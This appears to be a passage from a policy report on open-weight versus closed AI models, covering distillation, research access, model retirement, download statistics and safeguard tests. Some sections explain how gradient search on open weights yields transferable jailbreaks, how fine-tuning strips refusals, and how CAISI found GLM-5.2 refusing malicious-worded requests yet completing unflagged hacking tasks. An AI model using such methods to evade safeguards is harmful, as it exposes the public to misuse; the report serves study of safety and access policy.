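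The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left 37 days to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. That is enough for some fine-tuning but not for the main stage of training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

Weakness at hacking doesn't reliably indicate distillation either. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, the reverse of the pattern The Decoder describes. Closed models had also just made unusually large gains in hacking, so any model a few months behind would have looked especially weak at it. The weakness can also be deliberate. Moonshot reported that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1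 Pro*.

Distillation probably contributed to Kimi K3, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Benchmark scores cannot show this, because distillation, more training data and better methods can all produce the same score. Moonshot's training data or Anthropic's records of who sent requests to its models would be better evidence.

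## Research made possible or prevented by each kind of access

Benchmark tests need only an API, because the tester just sends questions and scores the answers. Researchers need more than an API to study how a model arrives at an answer or where an ability came from. Both open and closed models are common in research. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

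### API access and GPT-4's changing answers

With an API, a researcher can choose the questions, record the answers and ask again later. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this to test whether GPT-4 had changed since its launch. OpenAI offered dated versions, called snapshots, of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March and June 2023. The researchers gave all four snapshots the same tasks, including medical exam questions, programming problems and two kinds of mathematics.

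In one mathematics test, the model had to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. In the other, it had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The prompts in both tests included an instruction to reason step by step.

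| Test | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or not | GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 48.2% |

The June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning on the prime test. Its answers averaged about four characters, down from 638 in the March version, and it classified nearly every number as not prime. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference to the June version's score.

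The first version of the paper tested only primes, and the results looked far worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from the main stage of training, which developers rarely repeat because it costs so much. They fine-tune much more often, which changes the abilities the model displays. When the critics gave the models 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing. Even when the March version wrote out steps, it listed the possible divisors without checking them.

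Chen and colleagues' revised test, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, answers part of this objection. A model that called everything prime would have scored 50%, and the March version scored 84%. The critics got a different result because they used much harder composites, leaving out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which only about 5% have no factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March version could evidently recognise many easy composites, though it may have guessed at the hard ones.

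The answers that customers received got worse, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The June version wasn't attempting the steps, and a differently worded request might have brought them back. Researchers could detect the change through the API, but to explain it they would have needed OpenAI's fine-tuning data or both sets of weights.

### Retired models and lost experiments

Researchers can no longer repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026, and *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that it shut down the June snapshot on 23 October. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the answers, so others can check the scoring, but they cannot ask either model new questions. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown through its sales team.

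Many other studies have the same problem. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three big providers. By June 2026, the providers had retired or marked for retirement at least one model version used in 71.6% of these papers, and had already shut down at least one used in 34.3%. In 1,348 papers, every model used from those providers had been shut down.

These figures are already too low. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers and was still running in June. GPT-4o appears in 6,502, and OpenAI will shut down its last two dated snapshots on 14 January 2027. Only 14% of all mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. The name "GPT-4" alone does not identify which version was used, which matters because the March and June versions behaved so differently.

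*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. For 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. The true share is higher, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with about 15% of the mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one. They also read the abstracts with a GPT-4o snapshot, one of the two that OpenAI will withdraw in January. Dong and colleagues extracted the same kind of information with open-weight models, so anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat their work.

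Researchers who rent an open-weight model from a host still run some risk of losing access to it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it originally named disappeared from their hosts in June and July 2026. One was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which the study treats as lost to reviewers. But Google published the weights, so a reviewer could run the model elsewhere, though different settings might produce different answers.

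Model retirement is only one reason experiments cannot be repeated. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) found that studies using commercial models mostly had the same reproducibility problems as other software-engineering research. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. Eight studies did not name the model they used, referring only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

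Providers now give more warning than they once did. In 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. About a hundred academic papers had used it, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers, and through the API on request, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but not to keep others available, because the cost rises with each model it serves. Researchers can therefore repeat an old experiment on a retired Claude model only if Anthropic gives them access to it.

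### What the weights add

Someone with a language model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes at each stage of producing an answer, and change them to see what happens. They can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the weights or the input would alter the result. People using a model through an API normally can't do any of this.

Gradients are especially useful for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Instead of trying one wording after another, an attacker with gradients can use a program to estimate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and repeat the process until the model gives one. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so people would be unlikely to find them by hand. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient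 for Rigorous AI Audits* that researchers had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model, then using the prompts on the closed ones.

Interpretability researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. Casper and colleagues cite work with such tools that found evidence that models internally represent space and time, and that some directions in the activations correspond to something like truth.

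### What training data and checkpoints add

Weights do not show what text a model learned from. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues used the Pile, the public dataset used to train EleutherAI's models, to test whether those models had learned arithmetic or were relying on familiar numbers. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the Pile. They then gave GPT-J-6B, a predecessor of GPT-NeoX-20B, 5,000 questions that each multiplied a number below 100 by a number between 1 and 50.

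Their main measure was the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A model that had learned to multiply should have a gap near zero. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. On addition questions, it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gap almost disappeared when the model had to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero.

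Some of this correlation may have another cause, since round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common in writing and easy to multiply by. Roundness cannot explain all of it, though, because the model was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with the rarer 23, and neither is round.

#### Pythia

Razeghi and colleagues had only finished models, so they could not see when during training the effect arose. EleutherAI built Pythia to answer questions like this. It used the GPT-NeoX software to train models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, and a tool for looking up exactly what text a model had been trained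 on by each checkpoint. GPT-NeoX-20B had come with about as many checkpoints, but no matching models of other sizes.

The pairs of models provided evidence in the dispute about duplicates in training data, which EleutherAI had been unable to settle in 2022. Removing duplicates again brought no clear improvement in performance, and this time anyone could download both versions and check the result.

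Biderman and colleagues tested models at different points in training for a link between accuracy and how often relevant terms appeared in the training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, the link appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked it.

Biderman and colleagues also studied memorisation, counting a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The positions of memorised passages in the training data fitted a Poisson process, a standard model of events that occur at random but at a steady average rate. Several of them had expected the model to memorise more of what it read late in training, because it had had less time to absorb that text. The result means that a developer can't protect private text by placing it early or late in the training data. They suggest putting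 the most sensitive text first anyway, so that the developer can check for memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

A third experiment tested whether the pronouns in the training text cause gender bias in a model. Biderman and colleagues retrained four of the models from a late checkpoint on the same last 7% of the text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four became less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation, and the largest began to favour the opposite one. Since only the pronouns differed, they must have caused the change. Other researchers have used the same approach to test whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model safer.

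#### Why nobody could do this with GPT-4

Razeghi and colleagues noted that they could not have studied GPT-3 this way because its training data was private. GPT-4's training data is also private, so nobody outside OpenAI can count the numbers in it or look up which passages the model was trained on and when. Retraining GPT-4 from an earlier point would also require a checkpoint and the training code, and OpenAI released neither.

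Researchers can learn a little about a model's training data through an API. Biderman and colleagues say they first learned that Jurassic-1, a closed model from AI21 Labs, had been trained on the Pile when they extracted pieces of the dataset through the model's API. Its developers later confirmed this privately. The researchers could recognise the extracted text because the Pile was public. Extraction can show that a model was trained on a particular text, but not how often, and a failure to extract a text does not show that it was absent from the training data.

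### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit of a system's risks needs three kinds of access. "Black-box" access is limited to queries. "White-box" access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's data, code, documents and internal test results.

Much of Casper and colleagues' case rests on the limits of queries, which can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for examples and might miss them. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a probe to detect whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no probe can detect this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers on that basis.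 This would be stronger evidence than a set of harmless answers, but a probe can also miss information that is there, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can find abilities that the refusals hide. The Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 did not include fine-tuning. Access to data has let researchers find child-abuse material and hateful content that others had overlooked in widely used public datasets.

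*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box (query-only) access should be the minimum for any audit, because it works for every type of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and tests the system as it behaves in use. This is a good argument for testing products, since users encounter the model together with its filters. It is weaker if someone might steal the weights or fine-tune the model, because the filters and refusals may then be gone.

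#### Deeper access without public release

A developer can give auditors deeper access without publishing anything. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* lists the kinds of access that researchers use, including the ability to modify a model's internals and see its training data and earlier snapshots. The developer could grant any of these to selected people.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access to a model while reducing the risk of leaks. Auditors could send their programs to the developer's servers and receive only the results, perhaps after testing the programs on a mock model. This is hard to make secure, because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those for financial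 auditors could deter leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

These proposals address the objection that deeper audits would expose the weights, but developers still have to agree to them. Casper and colleagues think developers have strong reasons to limit access when no law requires them to grant it. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had involved only queries and limited documentation.

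By 2026, government testers had more access to closed models than ordinary customers did. CAISI, the US testing centre, had access to Mythos Preview and could switch off closed models' outer safeguards. Its published results are task scores, which testers can obtain through queries, so they do not show that it could examine the weights. Stanford HAI reports that the US government now requires advance notice of new models, which could give officials time to test them before release.

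Researchers without such arrangements have lost some access. Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of an API that lets outsiders alter a model without seeing its weights. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 for shutdown in October 2026 and is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning altogether.

Closed developers can also do white-box research themselves. They have the weights, checkpoints and data of models stronger than any outsiders can download, so they may find problems that nobody else could. But they decide what to publish and no outsider can repeat the work, so even research that makes a model safer may give the public little reason to believe it is safe.

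### The limits of open access

Many researchers cannot afford to run the largest open-weight models. Dong and colleagues found that the median open-weight model in language-processing papers had 8 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Models with 7 billion weights appeared in 12,198 papers, and models with 70 billion in 4,605.

Some researchers choose small models because they suit the question, but money evidently matters too. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions. The index is 0 if all institutions have equal shares and approaches 1 if a single institution has everything. In 2026, use of open-weight models above 70 billion weights was more concentrated, at 0.90, than use of closed models or open-weight models of up to 10 billion weights, both at 0.82–0.83. Even the small models that predate ChatGPT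 score about 0.81, so most of this inequality is not specific to large language models. Use of open-weight models also tended to be heavier in countries with higher national income. Use of closed models had the weakest link to wealth, which Dong and colleagues think is because an API requires no local hardware.

Most open-weight models also come without their training data, so researchers cannot use Razeghi and colleagues' method on them any more than on GPT-4. James Landay of Stanford HAI points out that outsiders also cannot study how the training data shaped these models' cultural assumptions. Researchers can do this kind of work on Pythia or Olmo, which are far less capable than the leading models.

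Results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. A researcher who tested only the Pythia models with fewer than 2.8 billion weights would have found little link between accuracy and how often terms appear in the training data. Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX-20B partly for this reason, arguing that many properties of large models "simply cannot be studied in smaller models". The same argument now applies to GPT-NeoX-20B, which is small by current standards.

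Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Jailbreaks developed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which researchers confirmed by trying them through an API. Researchers cannot use an API to confirm that a closed model shares an internal mechanism found in an open one, because only the closed model's developer can look inside it.

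## Download, usage and derivative-model records

Researchers, companies, hobbyists and public bodies download and adapt open-weight models, and supporters of open release expect this outside work to improve the models. Developers cannot track weights once they are downloaded, so most of the evidence comes from the Hugging Face Hub, which counts downloads and lets anyone who uploads a modified model name the one they started from.

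These records show a great deal of adaptation, most of it based on a few model families. They contain much less evidence about whether the adapted models are better. Almost none of the changes go back into the original weights.

### What a download count measures

The Hub counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its copy, while an automatic test may download the same small model thousands of times. Automatic tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that few people use for anything else.

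In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this kind of traffic from the Hub's internal records for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, covering images, speech and video as well as text. For many of their results, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because software often keeps fetching old models that people no longer choose.

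Raw download counts are far higher than those of Longpre and colleagues. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model used in search software. That is 70% of what Longpre and colleagues counted for all models in five years.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models, about 1,500 of them, from November 2023 to March 2026. It excludes models older than ChatGPT, including GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion, six times the total of a year earlier. Some of that growth may come from a change in method, because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes only from the data up to July 2025.

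### Shares by country and developer

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Their share then fell, at first because volunteers and small groups began adapting image generators, and later because of Chinese companies. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese language models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

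China took the lead in downloads in the same month that Lambert and Brand changed their method, so there would be reason to doubt that lead if downloads were the only evidence. But their counts of derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model, also shifted toward China, as did records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many providers.

Estimates of China's share vary. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41% of the past year's downloads, and AI World found more than 45% for recently uploaded models.

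| Source | What it counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year before March 2026 | 41% |
| AI World | 2025 downloads of popular recent models | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
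| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% |

Longpre and colleagues' figure for China's share is low partly because they credited each download to whoever uploaded the files. The largest uploader, LM Studio's community account, repackages other developers' models and had 16.4% of downloads. Qwen models downloaded from that account did not count towards China's share. DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6%. American uploaders had 15.8%, while unaffiliated individuals and online groups with no home country together had more than half.

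Download counts for a single developer can differ as much. Alibaba told reporters that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But theCUBE Research gives Alibaba's Qwen models only about 2 billion downloads over seven months. Alibaba may have counted downloads from other sites. Using the lower figure, Qwen has about five times as many downloads as Google, instead of seven.

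Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

### Thousands of derivatives, few base models

Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. By August it counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research, compared with 82,506 for Google's models and roughly 32,000 for Llama. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model whose uploader tagged it "Qwen".

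Lambert and Brand used a stricter test, counting a derivative only if it named a parent on their list and had more than five downloads. They excluded copies that had only been converted to run on personal computers. By this measure, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 11% on Meta's models. Derivatives often have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the Hub and found some that spanned many generations.

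Few of these models are downloaded often. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% of models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% receive 99.2% of the total. Hugging Face says that the top 200 models receive 49.6% of downloads. This looks like a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one week.

A derivative count shows how many people tried to change a model, whether or not they improved it. Some derivatives were clearly in demand. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the result had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026.

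Much of the most popular third-party work makes models easier to run. Three accounts that mainly repackage models, including LM Studio's, received over 22% of the downloads of recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data. They often use quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Quantized models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Quantization usually makes a model's answers slightly worse, but it lets many more people run the model on hardware they already own.

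### What people built from GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM

EleutherAI's software has stayed in use longer than its 20-billion-parameter model. The group reused the GPT-NeoX training code for Pythia, and Stability AI trained its StableLM language models with a modified version. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs many benchmarks on any model in the same way, was adopted more widely. BigScience used it to test BLOOM, and Hugging Face later used it for a public ranking of open models.

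Companies also fine-tuned the models. In 2023, Together turned GPT-NeoX-20B into a chat model. Databricks did the same with the largest Pythia model, using about 15,000 instructions and answers written by its employees. People still download the Pythia models often. The 160-million-weight version had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, though automated tests probably account for many of them, as they do for other very small models.

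BigScience, which developed BLOOM, also made its best-known derivative, BLOOMZ, by fine-tuning BLOOM on a large collection of tasks in 46 languages. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on English tasks alone also improved the model's performance in other languages it had been pretrained on.

In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) adapted versions of BLOOM with up to 7.1 billion weights to eight languages it had not been meant to learn, including German, Korean and Guarani. For the larger versions, training a small set of added weights worked better than further training of the whole model. It is also cheaper, which matters to speakers of languages that large companies neglect.

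### Whether improvements return to the original

Programmers who fix a fault in open-source software can send the correction to its maintainers, who review it and include it in the next version. EleutherAI's training code and test harness can be improved this way, but BLOOM's weights have not been. Anyone who downloads BLOOM today gets the 2022 model, without the German-language ability that Yong and colleagues added to their copies.

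Weights are hard to maintain jointly. Fine-tuning can change billions of numbers slightly, and no reviewer can tell what those changes do by reading them. Two people's improvements may also interfere with each other. Mistakes can also be harder to fix in weights than in code. A programmer could have corrected GPT-NeoX-20B's layer-norm mistake in the code in minutes, but the published weights had adjusted to it, so a corrected model would have needed more training.

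The closest equivalent to combining software changes is model merging, which blends the weights of several fine-tuned models. It is not widely used. Among the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

Improvements can still return to the original developer indirectly, because it can study what outsiders did and use the same method in its next model. Its competitors can do the same, and download records cannot trace this reuse. Outsiders also have less to work with. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39.8% in 2025. Without the data, outsiders can train the finished model further, but they cannot correct a fault in the original text and train the model again.

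Open release has produced many separate adaptations of a model and some shared tools, but not the steady joint improvement of one product that people might expect from the comparison with open-source software.

### Open and closed models in use

Download counts cannot show how open models compare with closed ones, because closed models cannot be downloaded. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, so closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open models.

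Open models had an even smaller share in a survey of US companies. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that they had 11% of business use, down from 19% a year earlier. Their share may be much larger on OpenRouter, where Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of 69 trillion tokens in one week of August 2026, according to Open Source For You. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so open models may have had very roughly half of OpenRouter's traffic that week.

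These sources disagree partly because they cover different customers. OpenRouter suits developers who want to compare prices and switch between models. A bank that has a contract with OpenAI doesn't need it, and most people who use ChatGPT have never heard of it. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere. The data probably overstate open models' share of the whole market. But neither OpenRouter's data nor a provider's sales figures include models that companies run on their own machines, and a survey counts these only if the respondent knows about them.

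Usage share and download counts can give opposite impressions of open models. Llama's share on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten leading open models each month, so the zero means Llama had dropped out of the top ten. Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model in its size class in May 2026, with 152.4 million downloads.

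Most of these sources also have an interest in the result. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, and four of the nine people who wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence* work there. Lambert and Brand collected their data to support a campaign for more American open models. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and Longpre and colleagues published their dataset so others could check it. Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads deserves less weight because it came in an emailed statement and is well above the other counts.

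### What users gain and lose

Open models are usually cheaper, both per token and, in AISI's tests, per completed task. Longpre and colleagues cite a sixfold difference in deployment cost. But the saving depends on keeping the hardware busy, so small companies are usually better off renting. If a company bought eight H100s for $200,000 to run Llama 3.1 405B, it would have to process 40 billion tokens to match the purchase price in rent, at $5 per million input tokens. It would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and staff.

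A company that runs a model itself can keep its data on its own machines. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the freedom to modify a model among the reasons people choose open ones. But Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines because the models come from China. The weights cannot send anything back to their developer, but without the training data a company cannot rule out that a model has learned to put hidden flaws into the code it writes.

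Owners of a copy of a model also decide when to change versions. GPT-4's customers had to move to another model when OpenAI retired it, and a US export order briefly cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare, others took advantage of that order. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as a model any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The US government reversed the order, but customers had learned that they could suddenly lose access to a closed model.

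Users of an open model may still depend on a particular cloud service, chip or program to run it, and theCUBE Research warns that the dependence then "has moved rather than disappeared". A second article in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia, which later struggled to change suppliers. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can move a downloaded model to another company's computers far more easily than it can replace a telephone network.

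Closed providers handle the hardware, updates and technical support, and their best models are still some months ahead of open ones. For routine work such as sorting documents, that lead may not matter, and a small fine-tuned model may be enough. A company that runs a quantized open model has to test that version itself, since its answers may differ from those of the original.

### Developers that have changed course

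RedMonk points out that sharing weights was normal before companies began closing models for commercial reasons, and cites AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, as an example. Developers have since moved both towards and away from open weights. After GPT-2, OpenAI published no more language-model weights until August 2025, when it made gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b available for download. According to State of AI, the models had an Apache 2.0 licence and reasoned nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

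The gpt-oss models were unusually popular. To compare new models with older ones of similar size, Lambert and Brand calculate

relative adoption = D / C₁₀

where D is a model's downloads a certain number of days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count that leading models in its size class had reached at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, against a threshold of 500,000, for a score of 4.8. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so its popularity was not just curiosity at launch. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed.

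Llama had made Meta the best-known open-weight developer, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark as a closed model. It later released an open model, Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites as small enough for a personal device. Like OpenAI, Meta now has both open and closed models. The chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories on the Hub in 2026. They have a commercial reason to release open models, since people need chips to run them.

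Chinese companies moved towards openness after DeepSeek-R1's success in January 2025. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see official support for openness as a response to China's shortage of computing power. Openness also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Alibaba also has a commercial reason, because it sells access to Qwen through its cloud service.

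Some observers expect this to end. *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) argued in May that people should no longer assume competitive open-weight models will always exist. Alibaba and Moonshot have since put tighter licences on their largest models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes talks in July between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, with a ban on public release among the options. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI.

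On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to such a model more freely than it could share the weights. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public, so the rules would not affect existing downloads. The public had until 15 November to comment.

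CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Webster (2026) had noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that people had been predicting such a turn since DeepSeek-R1, but open-weight releases had continued.

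## Tests of safeguards and dangerous capabilities

Much of the dispute over releasing weights is about safety. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards, so researchers often switch off some protections to run them. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get that help from the version people use. A model's results on the two can differ. A closed model may be more capable at hacking than any other available model and still refuse nearly every request to hack, while a weaker open-weight model may help anyone who asks.

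### What remains after a download

The developer of a closed model can protect it at several points, most of which depend on running the service. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can apply monitoring, filters or user bans to every copy, and that the developer loses these options permanently.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | Once the weights are public |
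|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Users can only try to get round them with prompts | They come with the weights, but the holder can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every customer | A host can add its own; a private user can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can investigate users and exclude them | Only hosts can do this, and only to their own customers |
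| Repair and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Old copies stay in use |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Absent unless a prompt or search supplies it | Still absent, though further training can put it back |

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals it was trained to give. The remaining protection for an open-weight model therefore comes from whoever runs it or from what the developer did before training ended.

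Most people rent large open models from hosts, so the hosts' safeguards matter. A company that offers a chatbot built on an open model has good reason to filter its inputs and outputs, and it can now use open tools to do so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such tools help operators who want to prevent misuse, but they don't stop a person who runs the model in order to misuse it.

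### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI published safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and of closed US models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It tested the closed models as the public gets them, with external filters in addition to their trained refusals. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the model's trained refusals, as a private user would. The results fairly represent what users of each kind of model would encounter, but they can't show which developer is better at training a model to refuse.

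The first test used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI worded them this way because much security work is the same whether a criminal or a defender does it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still complied with few requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

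In the second test, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI set it ten hacking tasks from ExploitBench and allowed up to 300 messages per task. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But the result fits CAISI's explanation that openly malicious wording triggers GLM-5.2's refusals, which do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack when that wording is missing.

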